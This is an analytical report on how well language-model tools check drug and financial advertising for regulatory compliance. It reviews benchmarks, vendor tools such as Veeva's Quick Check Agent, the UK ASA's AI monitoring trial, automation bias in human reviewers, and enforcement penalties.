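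Checking claims against evidence is closer to what a financial reviewer does. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) included such a check in a study of 120 AI-made product videos. A language model compared each claim in the script with the product's listing, to catch faults such as calling a suitcase "unbreakable" when the listing did not. In 60 of the 88 reviews where reviewers marked a script problem, the model had found nothing wrong with the script. The reviewers were the company's own staff and weren't applying advertising law. They also agreed poorly with one another about scripts (kappa 0.26), so some of those 60 cases may be differences of opinion rather than faults the model missed.

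## Tests on drug and health content: rule checks, evidence for claims and overall impression

*Are Two LLMs Better Than One?* (Mishra, Li and Girdhar, 2026) describes a system that the drug company Roche has piloted for checking emails, websites, promotional claims and other material. Its five modules cover language; regulatory and legal rules; brand voice and cultural sensitivity; technical content, such as doses and citations; and structure, such as templates and references.

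Roche's material must satisfy international and national codes as well as the company's own style guide, but a draft for one country need not meet another country's rules. The system therefore narrows the list of rules by country, use, topic and finally task, such as spelling or citations. Unlike Capital One's similarity search, this filter uses fixed categories, so it keeps a rule about missing warnings even when the draft contains none, but it will leave out any rule filed under the wrong country or topic.

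Two language models then check the draft against the remaining rules. Mishra and colleagues call the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the teacher and the cheaper one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the student. They give the student a more random setting so that it will raise points the teacher missed. Each model lists the rules that the draft seems to break, quotes the offending words and suggests a correction. The teacher then re-examines the objections that only one model raised. A person settles the remaining conflicts by accepting or rejecting each objection, and the system keeps these decisions to guide later reviews. In the pilot, the system handled about 2,000 requests a week at roughly two cents each.

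### What Roche's figures measure

The published figures for rule checking come from a test on AI regulation, not drug promotion. Mishra and colleagues used AIReg-Bench, a set of descriptions of AI systems, some of which violate the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published rates.

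| | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Two models and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.7% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Precision | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| F1 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| Violations in the test | about 88 | about 80 |
| Compliant cases in the test | about 64 | about 53 |

The combined system missed only 2 of 80 violations, but it flagged more than half of the compliant descriptions. If it did the same with advertising, a reviewer with 90 compliant drafts would have to dismiss objections to about 50 of them. A tool that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 73% on the cases in the left-hand column and 75% on those in the right. Gemini alone scored barely higher than that, and the combined system scored about eight points higher.

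The two columns should cover the same cases, which the paper counts as 120. But the rates imply about 153 cases for Gemini and 133 for the combined system, and rounding cannot explain a gap that large. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a difference in the cases. Missed violations fell from 10 to 2, though, a drop large enough that it probably reflects some real gain.

The results in the right-hand column also reflect a person's decisions, and the paper does not separate their effect from that of the second model. The test therefore does not show that a company could achieve 97.5% recall without the person.

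Adding a second model does not always help. In a smaller test on the AI Act's risk management article, Mishra and colleagues replaced Gemini Flash with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the student. Recall fell from 95% to 64%, and accuracy from 66% to 42%. The figures for this test are also flawed, because the paper reports a specificity of 60% for the all-Gemini pair, while the pair's other rates imply about 22%.

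When grading compliance on a scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human experts better than any other model in the comparison (weighted kappa 0.86). Yet when it had to answer yes or no, it flagged about two-thirds of the compliant cases. The two results can differ because weighted kappa gives partial credit for grades close to the expert's, while a yes-or-no verdict depends on the cutoff the tester chooses. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the high kappa for a tool that would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

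Mishra and colleagues tested the language checks separately, on health questions written by members of the public. The system found 92.5% of misspellings, 65% of words wrongly split or joined, 41.7% of punctuation errors, 25% of grammatical errors and 12.5% of informal or non-existent words. It did best on misspellings, which an ordinary spelling checker already handles. Professional copywriters make different mistakes from the public, so a drug company would have to repeat the test on its own drafts.

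### Objections to labels the FDA has approved

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, University at Buffalo researchers Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026) gave a language model the prescribing information for Humira, Lantus, Lipitor, Xanax and Zoloft, along with FDA regulations and guidance. The model summarised the sections on approved uses, specific patient groups and warnings, judged whether each section complied, and listed anything missing.

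The FDA had approved all five documents, so a careful reviewer should have found little wrong with them. The model summarised them well but produced a long list of faults for Humira, an arthritis drug with many other uses. For example, it objected that the document did not say whether patients should take Humira as an addition to a main treatment. The regulation requires that statement only for drugs whose approved use depends on such a treatment, but the model treated the requirement as unconditional.

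Other objections arose because the researchers had given the model the wrong guidance. For the section on specific groups of patients, they had supplied six guidance documents about clinical research. The model then faulted Humira's prescribing information for not discussing how to obtain children's assent and their parents' permission for research. It raised similar points about Lantus and Zoloft. Waikar and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements apply to trials, not labelling.

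Two of the authors checked the lists of missing items for Humira and Lipitor by hand and reported mixed results with some errors. The study gives neither recall nor specificity, and could not have measured recall because none of the documents contained known violations. The researchers also asked the model why the FDA or the makers had withdrawn Vioxx, Bextra and Rezulin, and it gave the right reasons. But that is a question about history, and a drug can turn out to be dangerous even if its labelling followed every rule.

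The same study shows that an answer can score well despite omissions. When the model assessed the statistical plan of a tuberculosis trial, a second model rated its answer 100% for faithfulness to the documents, but the answer scored only 65.9% on a measure that penalised missing details. It had left out important points about dose increases and departures from the protocol. An advertising reviewer that makes three accurate comments on a draft with six faults would also score perfectly for faithfulness.

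The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) addresses the problem of conditions more directly. MedGuard is a *guardrail*, a model that checks the answers of other AI systems, in this case medical ones. Its developers attach each training label to a stated criterion, so an answer can be safe on drug interactions and still break a professional rule. The model also has to check whether a rule or guideline applies to the particular patient.

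In one of the report's examples, an AI system recommends a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol level of 195 and cites a US guideline that excludes patients with levels above 190. A statin may still be the right treatment, but the guideline does not support the recommendation. A drug advertisement has the same fault if it cites a trial in adults to support a claim about teenagers.

The developers tested the model on 11 sets of cases, eight of text and three that include images. The average F1 was 82.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version, 82.4% for the 9-billion version and 87.4% for the 27-billion version. The developers also built the benchmark, which probably helped their model in comparisons with general models. The compliance cases concern matters such as prescribing without authority and falsifying medical documents, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the model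 would review an advertisement.

LingSante MedGuard treats an answer as unsafe if there is too little information to show that it is safe. That policy would suit claims in drug advertising, since a company is supposed to have evidence for a claim before making it. But it would also lead to objections whenever somebody forgot to attach a reference, and a test that scored only the advertisement's final wording would count many of those objections as false alarms.

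### Checking a claim against its source

The first Ostrevan draft contains the sentence "7 in 10 people with arthritis responded to Ostrevan, with relief in as little as two weeks." An automated checker first has to extract the claims about the share of patients who responded, the kind of patients and the speed of relief. It then looks for a passage about each claim and judges whether the passage supports it. A mistake in extraction or search can make the final judgement worthless, however good the model is at comparing two texts.

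In *SciClaims*, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2025) automated all of this with a small Llama 3 model and 4.7 million medical research abstracts. They ran the system on 120 documents and had a larger language model grade the results. Based on its grades, 76% of the extracted claims were sound, and at least one of the five abstracts retrieved for each claim was useful in about 68% of cases. The final verdict was right for 66% of the sound claims, so the system got both the claim and the verdict right about half the time (0.76 × 0.66 = 0.50).

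On a separate set of human-labelled scientific claims, SciClaims had an F1 of 68%, against 73% for an older model trained specially for the task. Both results come from technology that is now well out of date. A more lasting problem is that the extraction instructions call for general statements without narrative context. That suits literature searches, but in an advertisement the context may decide whether a claim is lawful. For example, the model could turn "In adults whom an older drug had not helped, 70% responded by week 12" into "Ostrevan is effective against arthritis", and the checker would then judge a broader claim than the company made.

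Another weakness of searching abstracts is that an abstract can present a trial too favourably. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) quotes one in which 42.2% of patients benefited from one cancer treatment and 36.1% from another. A difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.26). A checker would correctly find support for "42% of patients benefited", although the trial had not shown that the treatment worked better than the other. The paper also cites a 2014 experiment in which favourable wording of this kind led clinicians and researchers to rate treatments as more beneficial, even though the main result was not statistically significant.

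In MLR review, the marketing team has usually linked each claim to a passage in an article, but that passage may support a claim that the rest of the article undermines. A tool that reads only the linked passages would miss this.

The best recent test of the final judgement gives the model both the claim and the passage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *How Are Citations Wrong?*) assembled 1,453 sentences that cite research papers, mostly on machine learning, with the relevant passage from each source. The passage supports the sentence in 504 cases. The rest are unsupported, usually because researchers had deliberately distorted a correct sentence or paired it with the wrong passage. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to label each citation as correct or name the kind of fault. The table gives the range of the models' F1 scores for some of the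 labels.

| Label | Number of cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 504 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Passage has nothing to support the claim | 431 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Wrong number | 85 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Claim is broader than the evidence | 74 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Claim is narrower than the evidence | 61 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| Passage supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19 to 0.43 |

Models almost always recognised when a passage was unrelated to the claim. They were much worse at naming the faults that matter most in drug advertising, where the source is real and relevant but does not fully support the claim. For example, the claim "Ostrevan relieves arthritis" is broader than a trial in adults with rheumatoid arthritis can support. The Alymsys brochure had the opposite fault, citing a general article for a statement about one drug.

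A model could get these low scores and still flag most of the overstated claims, because calling an over-broad claim a "wrong detail" counted as an error. A copywriter might still have corrected a claim flagged that way. Liu and colleagues therefore merged all the faults into a single "incorrect" label, and they report F1 scores of 92% to 97% averaged over the two remaining labels.

Those figures conflict with the table. Merging the faults cannot change the F1 for "correct", which was 0.86 at best, so the average could not exceed 93% even with a perfect score for "incorrect". A model could score 0.86 for "correct" by passing about 160 of the 949 faulty citations and rejecting no sound ones, or by rejecting about 125 sound citations and passing no faulty ones. The published results therefore don't show how often a current model passes an overstated claim. The models seldom missed an unrelated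 passage, so most of the faults they passed were probably subtle.

The models' written reasoning showed that some of them missed errors because they silently corrected a wrong name or a garbled technical term before judging the citation. In a drug advertisement, the equivalent mistake would be reading one drug's name as another's because the other name fits the rest of the sentence. A simple program that compares names and doses character by character would not make that mistake.

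The right labels are open to some dispute. Two researchers who independently labelled samples of the faulty citations agreed with kappas of 0.76 and 0.63, and disagreed most over borderline cases. Human authors also often misreport their sources. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that found errors in about 25% of quotations from other work, and major errors in about 12%. A reviewer, human or machine, should therefore be wary of a claim whose only reference is an article describing someone else's trial.

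Comparing a claim with its source will not reveal a risk that the draft omits, and a model's memory is a poor substitute for the warnings in the prescribing information. *LABEL* (2026) found that general writing mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, an imbalance absent from FDA labels. In multiple-choice tests, language models' answers reflected the general writing rather than the labels. A model that reviews an advertisement from memory may therefore have the same bias toward benefits as the copywriter and fail to notice a missing contraindication.

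### Images and overall impression

In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge pictures in advertising. They began with 126 rulings by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, which investigates complaints about advertisements. The rulings covered financial products, medicines and health products, alcohol, gambling and other subjects. They used image generators to produce ten new pictures for each case, then made compliant versions by removing or correcting whatever broke the rule and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

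| Model | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B with the researchers' method | 69.8% | 74.9% |

Gemini found nearly all the violations, but its F1 was much lower than its recall, which suggests many false alarms. If both scores count the same units, about 55% of its objections were correct, compared with about 81% for the researchers' method, which found fewer violations.

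Kim and colleagues' method turns a rule into a set of yes-or-no questions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Other programs look for the relevant objects and words in the picture, and ordinary code combines the answers. They illustrate this with an online casino advertisement that featured a cartoon mascot. Before October 2022, the British rule prohibited gambling advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults, and the mascot passed. The revised rule forbids strong appeal to children, regardless of the appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to prevent the harm. When the researchers converted the new rule into questions, the same picture failed.

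Splitting up the rule does not make it any easier to judge whether a mascot appeals strongly to children. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reason by analogy with earlier cases, which is much of what a regulatory reviewer does when reading OPDP letters. The answer key is also limited because the authority ruled on the original advertisements and never saw the generated pictures. Some of its rulings depend on evidence that the advertiser supplied, which no picture can show.

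The news previews in *What's Left Unsaid?* come closer to testing overall impression, because the headline and picture in each are accurate, yet half of the 1,000 test previews are misleading. The models also received the full article, much as a drug reviewer has the prescribing information.

| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Harmless previews passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
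| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 81% |
| OMGuard, a specially trained 8B model | 88% | 84% |

Reasoning at length helped the small model detect more misleading previews, but it only made the large model object more often. If one in ten previews were misleading, instead of half, about 80% of the small reasoning model's objections would be wrong, compared with about 32% for the large model without reasoning.

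The specially trained model describes what a reader would gather from the preview alone, then from the whole article, and compares the two. This is close to how OPDP compares the impression an advertisement gives with the evidence.

Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only the previews that both labeled the same way. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels. But this selection removes the kind of draft over which lawyers and the FDA disagree, such as the Ozempic video.

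There is less evidence on video. The Chinese short-video test by Yang and colleagues dealt mainly with predefined types of violation. Roche's system accepts videos, but Mishra and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them. No published test appears to measure whether a model can tell when a cheerful scene distracts viewers from the spoken risks, which OPDP said happened in the Brukinsa advertisement. Simpler checks, such as comparing on-screen text with the voiceover, don't require judging how the advertisement affects viewers.

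### Four supported sentences

Suppose that the makers of Ostrevan have corrected the faults in their first advertisement and now draft a web page:

> **More good mornings.** Ostrevan is for adults with rheumatoid arthritis whom an older medicine has not helped. In a 12-week trial, 7 in 10 patients on Ostrevan responded, meaning that their symptoms eased by at least a fifth. In some patients, symptoms eased by 70% or more. Serious infections occurred in 2 in 100. (Photograph: a woman of about sixty paddling a kayak.)

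The claim checker compares each sentence with the passage that the marketing team has linked to it.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approved patients | The prescribing information gives the same group | Supported |
| 7 in 10 responded | 70% on Ostrevan, 42% on placebo | Supported |
| Some improved by 70% or more | 5% on Ostrevan, 2% on placebo | Supported |
| Serious infections in 2 in 100 | 2% on Ostrevan; the prescribing information warns that infections can be fatal | Supported |

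All four verdicts are right, but a patient who reads the page will probably expect a good chance of returning to an active life. In the trial, only 28 more patients in every 100 responded on Ostrevan than on placebo, and even quite a modest improvement could count as a response. Only 3 more in every 100 had the kind of improvement the photograph suggests. The patient also wouldn't learn from the page that the infections can kill.

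*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a study of misleading news, sorts omissions into eight types. This page contains two of them, leaving out comparative data and playing down a risk. A more accurate claim checker would not help, because every sentence has support. The team could add separate checks for a placebo result and for the word "fatal". But those checks would pass a draft that put both in small grey type at the foot of the page, and OPDP objected to the Niktimvo website even though the site defined its terms.

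A model could instead follow the method of *What's Left Unsaid?* and compare what a patient would expect after reading the page with what the trial and the prescribing information support. The first account might be "most people who take this get much better" and the second "about a quarter of patients gain at least modest relief because of the drug". A large gap is a reason to send the page to a person, but it does not prove that the page is misleading, since the model is only guessing what patients would think. The medical reviewer might reply that the page defines a response in plain words, and only a survey of patients could show who was right.

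If the company accepts the objection, it can put the placebo figures beside the two results, say that few patients improved by 70%, and add that infections can be fatal. The photograph also needs to change. *What's Left Unsaid?* reports that rewording the headline could not fix some misleading previews, because the false impression came from the picture. If the kayak stayed at the top of the page, many patients would still expect a recovery that very few people in the trial had.

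## Review tools in use and the people who work with them

Drug companies already run drafts through language models before MLR review. The tool with the fullest public description is Quick Check Agent, launched in late 2025 by Veeva, whose PromoMats software stores promotional material and routes it to reviewers. Almost everything published about the tool comes from Veeva, which sells it. Veeva (2025) says the tool is meant to raise editorial, brand and compliance points before a draft reaches the reviewers, so it comments on drafts but does not approve them.

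Veeva's Quick Check Agent runs a set of checks as soon as a user opens its panel, according to the company's *Using Quick Check Agent*. Customers can't edit the checks or add new ones.

| Check | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Mistakes, allowing for industry terms |
| Phrase assessment | Promotional or potentially misleading wording |
| Boxed warning (US only) | Whether the drug needs the FDA's most prominent kind of warning and, if so, whether the draft has one in the right format and place |
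| Important safety information (US only) | Whether each statement in the company's standard safety text is present, missing or reworded |
| Privacy and unsubscribe links | Whether the draft needs them and has them |
| Accessibility | Barriers for readers with disabilities, such as poor contrast |

The safety check could flag that the Ostrevan web page with the kayak leaves out the warning about fatal infections, but only if somebody has linked the company's safety text to the draft. Otherwise the tool marks the check as "Not Applicable". None of the checks compares a claim with its reference or assesses what a photograph implies, so the tool would probably miss the omitted placebo results and the kayak photograph.

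A tick beside the boxed warning check means only that a box is there and looks right, because the check does not cover the text of the warning. The tool rejects documents with audio or video, which rules out material like the Brukinsa and Ozempic advertisements. It also rejects documents longer than 100 pages and, according to a Veeva set-up guide, ignores the images in any document longer than 20 pages.

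Results also depend on how each customer sets the tool up, so one customer's false alarm rate would be a poor guide to another's. A company may keep short, medium and full versions of its safety text in one document that covers several uses of the drug. Unless an administrator specifies which version belongs with which kind of material, the tool treats them all as relevant and may report that a web banner lacks statements written for a long brochure. The administrator's labels must match the stored ones exactly, so the matching fails if the system stores "web_banner__c" and the administrator types "web_banner".

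Users can also tell the tool to stop flagging a particular term. By default, this applies only to the same brand, country and language. The phrase check automatically accepts wording from the company's library of approved claims. That should cut false alarms, but a claim that was fair in one context can mislead in another. For example, "In some patients, symptoms eased by 70% or more" might be acceptable in a table beside the placebo result but misleading under the picture of the kayak.

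A company can stop a draft from moving forward until the tool has run. But Veeva does not audit the results or make them available for reports, and the software discards the flags unless a user saves them as comments. A customer has to keep its own count of how many flags its staff accept.

### What users and companies report

Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026) summarises a survey of 101 people at ten drug companies. About 39% review material, another 39% create or submit it, and the rest mostly coordinate the process. Of the 94 who answered a question about concerns, 48% had some. They raised accuracy, traceability, data privacy and human oversight, but Veeva does not say how many people named each. Nearly two-thirds felt comfortable using AI tools in their daily work.

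This is a vendor's survey, and the ten companies belonged to a focus group for the vendor's AI product. Group members chose whom to ask in their own organisations, so people who distrust such tools may be underrepresented, and the 48% could be too low for the industry.

The answers about everyday work are probably less affected by this. When asked what they most often spend time correcting, 82% of the 65 people who replied chose unsupported claims or missing references; 42% chose spelling, grammar and punctuation; and 31% chose incomplete or incorrect safety information. Quick Check Agent's published list covers language errors and safety information but not unsupported claims or missing references. Respondents also wanted a tool that validates scientific statements and detects missing references. In the citation tests, models were weakest at this kind of check when a source supported only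 part of a claim.

The 52 people who answered a question about the future expected AI to drive 38% of the MLR process in 2028. Veeva is more ambitious. It aims to cut manual labour by 70% within five years with a newer product, Falcon MLR, according to its *AI for PromoMats*, though that figure is a sales target and not a measurement.

Veeva reports that Moderna adopted Quick Check Agent to handle more material without hiring more people, and describes a four-month pilot of the tool at Boehringer Ingelheim. No drug company or broker appears to have published the figures that would show whether such a tool works, which are the time it saves per draft, the share of its flags that reviewers accept, and the number of violations later found in drafts it passed. Roche has published the volume and cost of its pilot, but not those figures. Tencent's live trial comes closer to providing this evidence,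 but it tested a platform's checks on other companies' advertisements.

### Regulators' own monitoring

Regulators also use AI, mainly to search material that is already public. When the FDA announced its enforcement campaign in September 2025, it said it was already using AI and other technology to find and review drug advertisements, but it gave no accuracy figures. Mondaq's *HHS and FDA Attempt to Crackdown on Deceptive DTC Rx Drug Advertising* notes that the agency did not describe its methods or say how they differed from its earlier monitoring.

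We therefore cannot say how many of the recent letters began with a model's flag. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* suggests that AI could make up for OPDP's lost staff but might also put more factual errors into the letters. The agency's plans may have changed since. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

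FINRA is at an earlier stage. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) says it is exploring ways to use AI in its own reviews of communications, and that firms may use such tools too if they vet, test and monitor them. FINRA says about 40% of its employees use an internal chat tool each week. It has also built tools that summarise investors' complaints and comments on proposed rules, but those don't judge advertisements.

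The UK Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has published much more about its Active Ad Monitoring system. The system collects advertisements from social media, search results and websites, and AI models pick out those that concern a chosen topic or may break a rule. Each week the ASA's experts receive a list of likely problems with explanations, according to the ASA's briefing note, and they decide what to do.

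The ASA's AI monitoring system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024 and nearly 60 million in 2025. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* says companies amended or removed 22,383 advertisements that year as a result of all the ASA's work, including its handling of more than 40,000 complaints. The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* credits all 22,383 to the AI system, but the annual report does not support this. The article also links the system to 68 formal rulings, 23% of the total, which is a better measure of its contribution.

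Some of those cases involve Britain's ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public. The ASA used the system's findings to start investigating advertisements for weight-loss injections. In July 2025 it banned a HealthExpress advertisement that showed part of an injection pen, mentioned a "once-a-week" treatment and offered a 10% discount. The ASA's experts decided that the advertisement promoted a prescription drug, and in the same set of rulings they established that an advertisement can break the ban without naming the product. A model can now search for similar pictures and phrases, but people first had to decide what the rule covered.

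### A measured trial on alcohol advertisements

The ASA has published accuracy figures for one use of the system, a trial described in its *Pulse Report* (2025). A language model compared nearly 6,000 online advertisements from early 2025 with all the British rules on alcohol advertising. The prompt included the rules, examples from past rulings and principles that the ASA's experts apply. Experts then reviewed every advertisement the model flagged and a sample of the rest.

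Precision was about 40% and recall about 65%. The ASA judged 2% of alcohol advertisements very likely to break the rules and another 2% borderline. If 4% of 6,000 advertisements had a possible problem, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible problem | 156 | 84 | 240 |
| Compliant | 234 | 5,526 | 5,760 |
| Total | 390 | 5,610 | 6,000 |

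The ASA reports that the model did very well on definite rules and had more difficulty with rules that need context or subjective judgement, but it does not give separate figures for the two kinds. One definite rule requires advertisements for alcohol-free drinks to state the drink's alcohol content prominently. About 48% of the advertisements for these drinks had potential problems, almost all because this statement was missing or unclear. The ASA assessed these advertisements separately, and the table does not include them.

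The report illustrates the model's reasoning with five mock advertisements, and the experts agreed at least partly with the model on all five. They rejected about six in ten of its flags overall, so the examples make it look more reliable than it was. The model dates from 2025 at the latest, and a current one might do better. Even so, this is one of the few tests in which a regulator's own experts judged a model's verdicts on real advertisements.

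### Why suspects are easier to find than clean drafts

The results in the table are useful to a regulator. If the ASA's experts had picked 390 advertisements at random, they would have found about 16 with possible problems, whereas the 390 the model picked contained about 156. The 84 it missed were already public, and the ASA would probably not have seen most of them anyway.

A firm that used the same model to clear its own drafts would be in a much worse position, because it would approve and publish the 84 advertisements that the model missed. The regulator benefits as long as flagged advertisements contain more problems than a random sample would, but the firm also needs the unflagged ones to be nearly free of problems.

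The regulator also needs less from each review. One clear breach is enough for it to contact the advertiser, even if the model missed five others, but a pre-reviewer should find all six before publication. A regulator can also limit its search to a topic that models handle well. The ASA has since used its system to study environmental claims in more than 7 million advertisements, including how often they appear and what language they use. A firm, however, has to review whatever its marketing team writes.

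The pre-reviewer also has to check the evidence for a claim before the company publishes it, whereas the regulator can ask the company for proof afterward if the claim looks doubtful.

Monitoring is also difficult when violations are very rare. After its 2023 rulings against misleading green claims by airlines, the ASA monitored about 140,000 advertisements and found five clear breaches. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of compliant advertisements would have produced about 1,400 false alarms. The ASA treats the result as a sign of high compliance, which is plausible, but it has not said what share of breaches its search would catch.

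The ASA does not let its ad monitoring system decide cases. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* states that AI cannot make the careful judgements that regulation requires, and that people could not look through so many advertisements without AI.

### Ranking pages for human review

Companies could use the same approach on their own published material. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* describes an audit of 56,198 pages from 84 websites and sub-sites, collected in May 2026. Most are information pages, not advertisements, but they describe treatments and benefits, and German health advertising law can apply to them.

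Fixed rules and a cheap language model first sorted the pages. They gave 37,983 pages low priority and sent the other 18,215 to a language model for closer review. This review produced 35,998 notes on passages that might need attention, and 21,452 of those notes went into a queue for people to review. The most widespread type of note, found on 67 of the 84 sites, marked passages to check against advertising law or its sources.

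These notes are not confirmed errors. Ranking reduces the amount of reading, but in this case a specialist who spent ten minutes on each note in the queue would still need about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years.

Ordinary software then checked whether each passage the model quoted appeared on the page. It found 31,347 of the quotations, or 87%, and failed to find 4,631. Any firm could copy this cheap test, though finding a quotation does not show that the model's criticism is right. If a quotation is missing, the model may have invented it or the software may have captured the page incorrectly, and either way a person should look before acting on the note.

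The audit's two reliability tests compared models with each other, not with people. In the first, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 182 flagged cases into three groups: keep for review, check the source, and low value. They agreed on 75.8% of the cases (kappa 0.532). Claude kept eight cases for review and DeepSeek kept one. Two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

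The second test covered the low-priority pages, where a missed problem would be likely to stay missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reread 300 of them and flagged a possible problem on 100, including 42 that it rated as material. The sample deliberately favoured risky subjects, so this rate cannot be applied to all low-priority pages. Gemini flagged only one of the 30 pages chosen for having few warning signs, but 22 of the 60 on medical topics. A firm using such a ranking would do well to have people spot-check the low-priority medical pages.

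The audit also had to account for changes in the law. If a page and the model reviewing it are out of date in the same way, the model finds nothing wrong. The workflow therefore used a list of selected legal and medical changes to send affected pages for a source check. A broker-dealer could do the same for target returns when FINRA's new exception takes effect.

### What people do with the flags

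Most of these systems rely on a person to correct the model. Because of automation bias, however, the reviewer may accept a wrong flag or stop looking closely at anything the tool has not flagged. The second error is more dangerous in pre-review because nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to check again.

Suppose a careful reviewer working alone finds 70% of violations and a tool finds 65%, the ASA model's recall. If the reviewer accepts every correct flag, the share of violations they find together depends on how well the reviewer still reads the material the tool didn't flag.

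| Share of unflagged violations that the reviewer finds | Violations found in all |
|---|---|
| 70%, as when working alone | 89.5% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 14% | 70% |
| None | 65% |

The tool helps as long as the reviewer finds more than about one in seven of the violations it misses. Below that, the firm would catch more violations without it. The first row is probably too optimistic even for an attentive reviewer, because the violations a model misses may also be hard for people to spot.

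No published experiment appears to have given compliance reviewers the same advertisements with and without a model's flags. The ASA trial offers a little evidence about the first kind of error. Its experts rejected most of the flags, so they were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested. But they knew which advertisements the model had flagged, and might have passed more of them if they had not known.

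Experiments in other fields have found both errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid monitored less well than those without it. They missed events the aid had not announced, and followed its wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it.

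Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Advertising review differs in that a compliance officer usually has longer to think and can look up the rule. But both tasks involve searching mostly acceptable material for a few faults, and there is no obvious reason why lawyers would be immune to the same bias.

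The way a tool presents its results could make reviewers more or less likely to misread them. Quick Check Agent puts a green tick beside each check that finds no issue. A hurried reviewer could take the tick beside "Boxed Warning" to mean that the warning is correct, but the check doesn't cover the warning's wording. A label such as "Warning present; wording not checked" would be harder to misread.

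A firm could also ask reviewers to read the draft and write down their objections before they see the model's. This protects their independent judgement but gives up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A less time-consuming option is to do this for a random sample of drafts, and to plant a few faults that the tool is known to miss. If reviewers find fewer of the planted faults after the firm introduces the tool than before, they have started to rely on it.

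### Changes after approval

Even a perfect review covers only the version of an advertisement that the reviewer saw. Meta and Google offer settings that use AI to write extra headlines, reword text or alter pictures after the advertiser uploads it. The platforms use these changes to find versions that attract more clicks, and some of the settings may be on unless the advertiser turns them off.

Larkfield's principal might approve the headline "The fund returned 9% a year over the past three years" with a sentence about the risk of loss below it. If the platform shortens the headline to "Earn 9% a year", a statement about the past becomes a promise, which Rule 2210 forbids. Expanding or cropping an image can do similar damage if it contains the risk warning. In both cases the advertisement in the firm's file differs from the one investors saw.

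Some formats cause this problem without any rewriting. In these, the advertiser supplies several headlines and descriptions, and the platform chooses which to show together. Ten headlines and four descriptions make 40 pairs. If the only mention of risk is in one description, 30 of the pairs leave it out, even though a principal has approved every sentence. A language model could read all 40 in seconds and is much better suited to this than a tired reviewer.

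For regulated products, the simplest protection is to turn off the settings that rewrite text or pictures and to fix the risk statement in place where the platform allows it. The firm should then compare what the platform shows with the approved version, using ordinary software to detect changed words. This comparison is especially important for a British signatory who has certified a drug advertisement in its final form.

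## What missed violations and false alarms cost

How readily a review tool should flag drafts depends on the consequences of missed violations and false alarms. Mishra and colleagues at Roche call a missed violation the most critical error in compliance work, while Purpura and colleagues at Capital One worry about the people whose content a model wrongly flags.

A missed violation can reach customers or patients. An investor may buy the Larkfield fund expecting 14% a year, or a patient may take Ostrevan without knowing that the infections can kill. The firm may have to withdraw the advertisement, compensate customers and pay a penalty.

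Published penalties vary widely. FINRA fined M1 Finance $850,000 in March 2024 because influencers' posts on its behalf were unbalanced or misleading. Webull agreed to pay $1.6 million in a similar case involving more than 400 influencers, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FINRA Obtains $1.6M Settlement Over Influencer Posts*. Nine investment advisers paid a total of $1.24 million, an average of about $138,000 each, over unsubstantiated advertisements, according to BenefitsPRO's *SEC fines 9 more investment advisors $1.2M in ongoing marketing rule crackdown* (2024).

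A single sentence can be enough to start an enforcement case. Meridian Financial, a Massachusetts adviser, said on its website that it "refuse[d] all conflicts of interest", although it disclosed conflicts elsewhere. Meridian paid $75,000, according to Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review SEC Enforcement Against Investment Advisers* (2025), but that sum also covered record-keeping and compliance failures.

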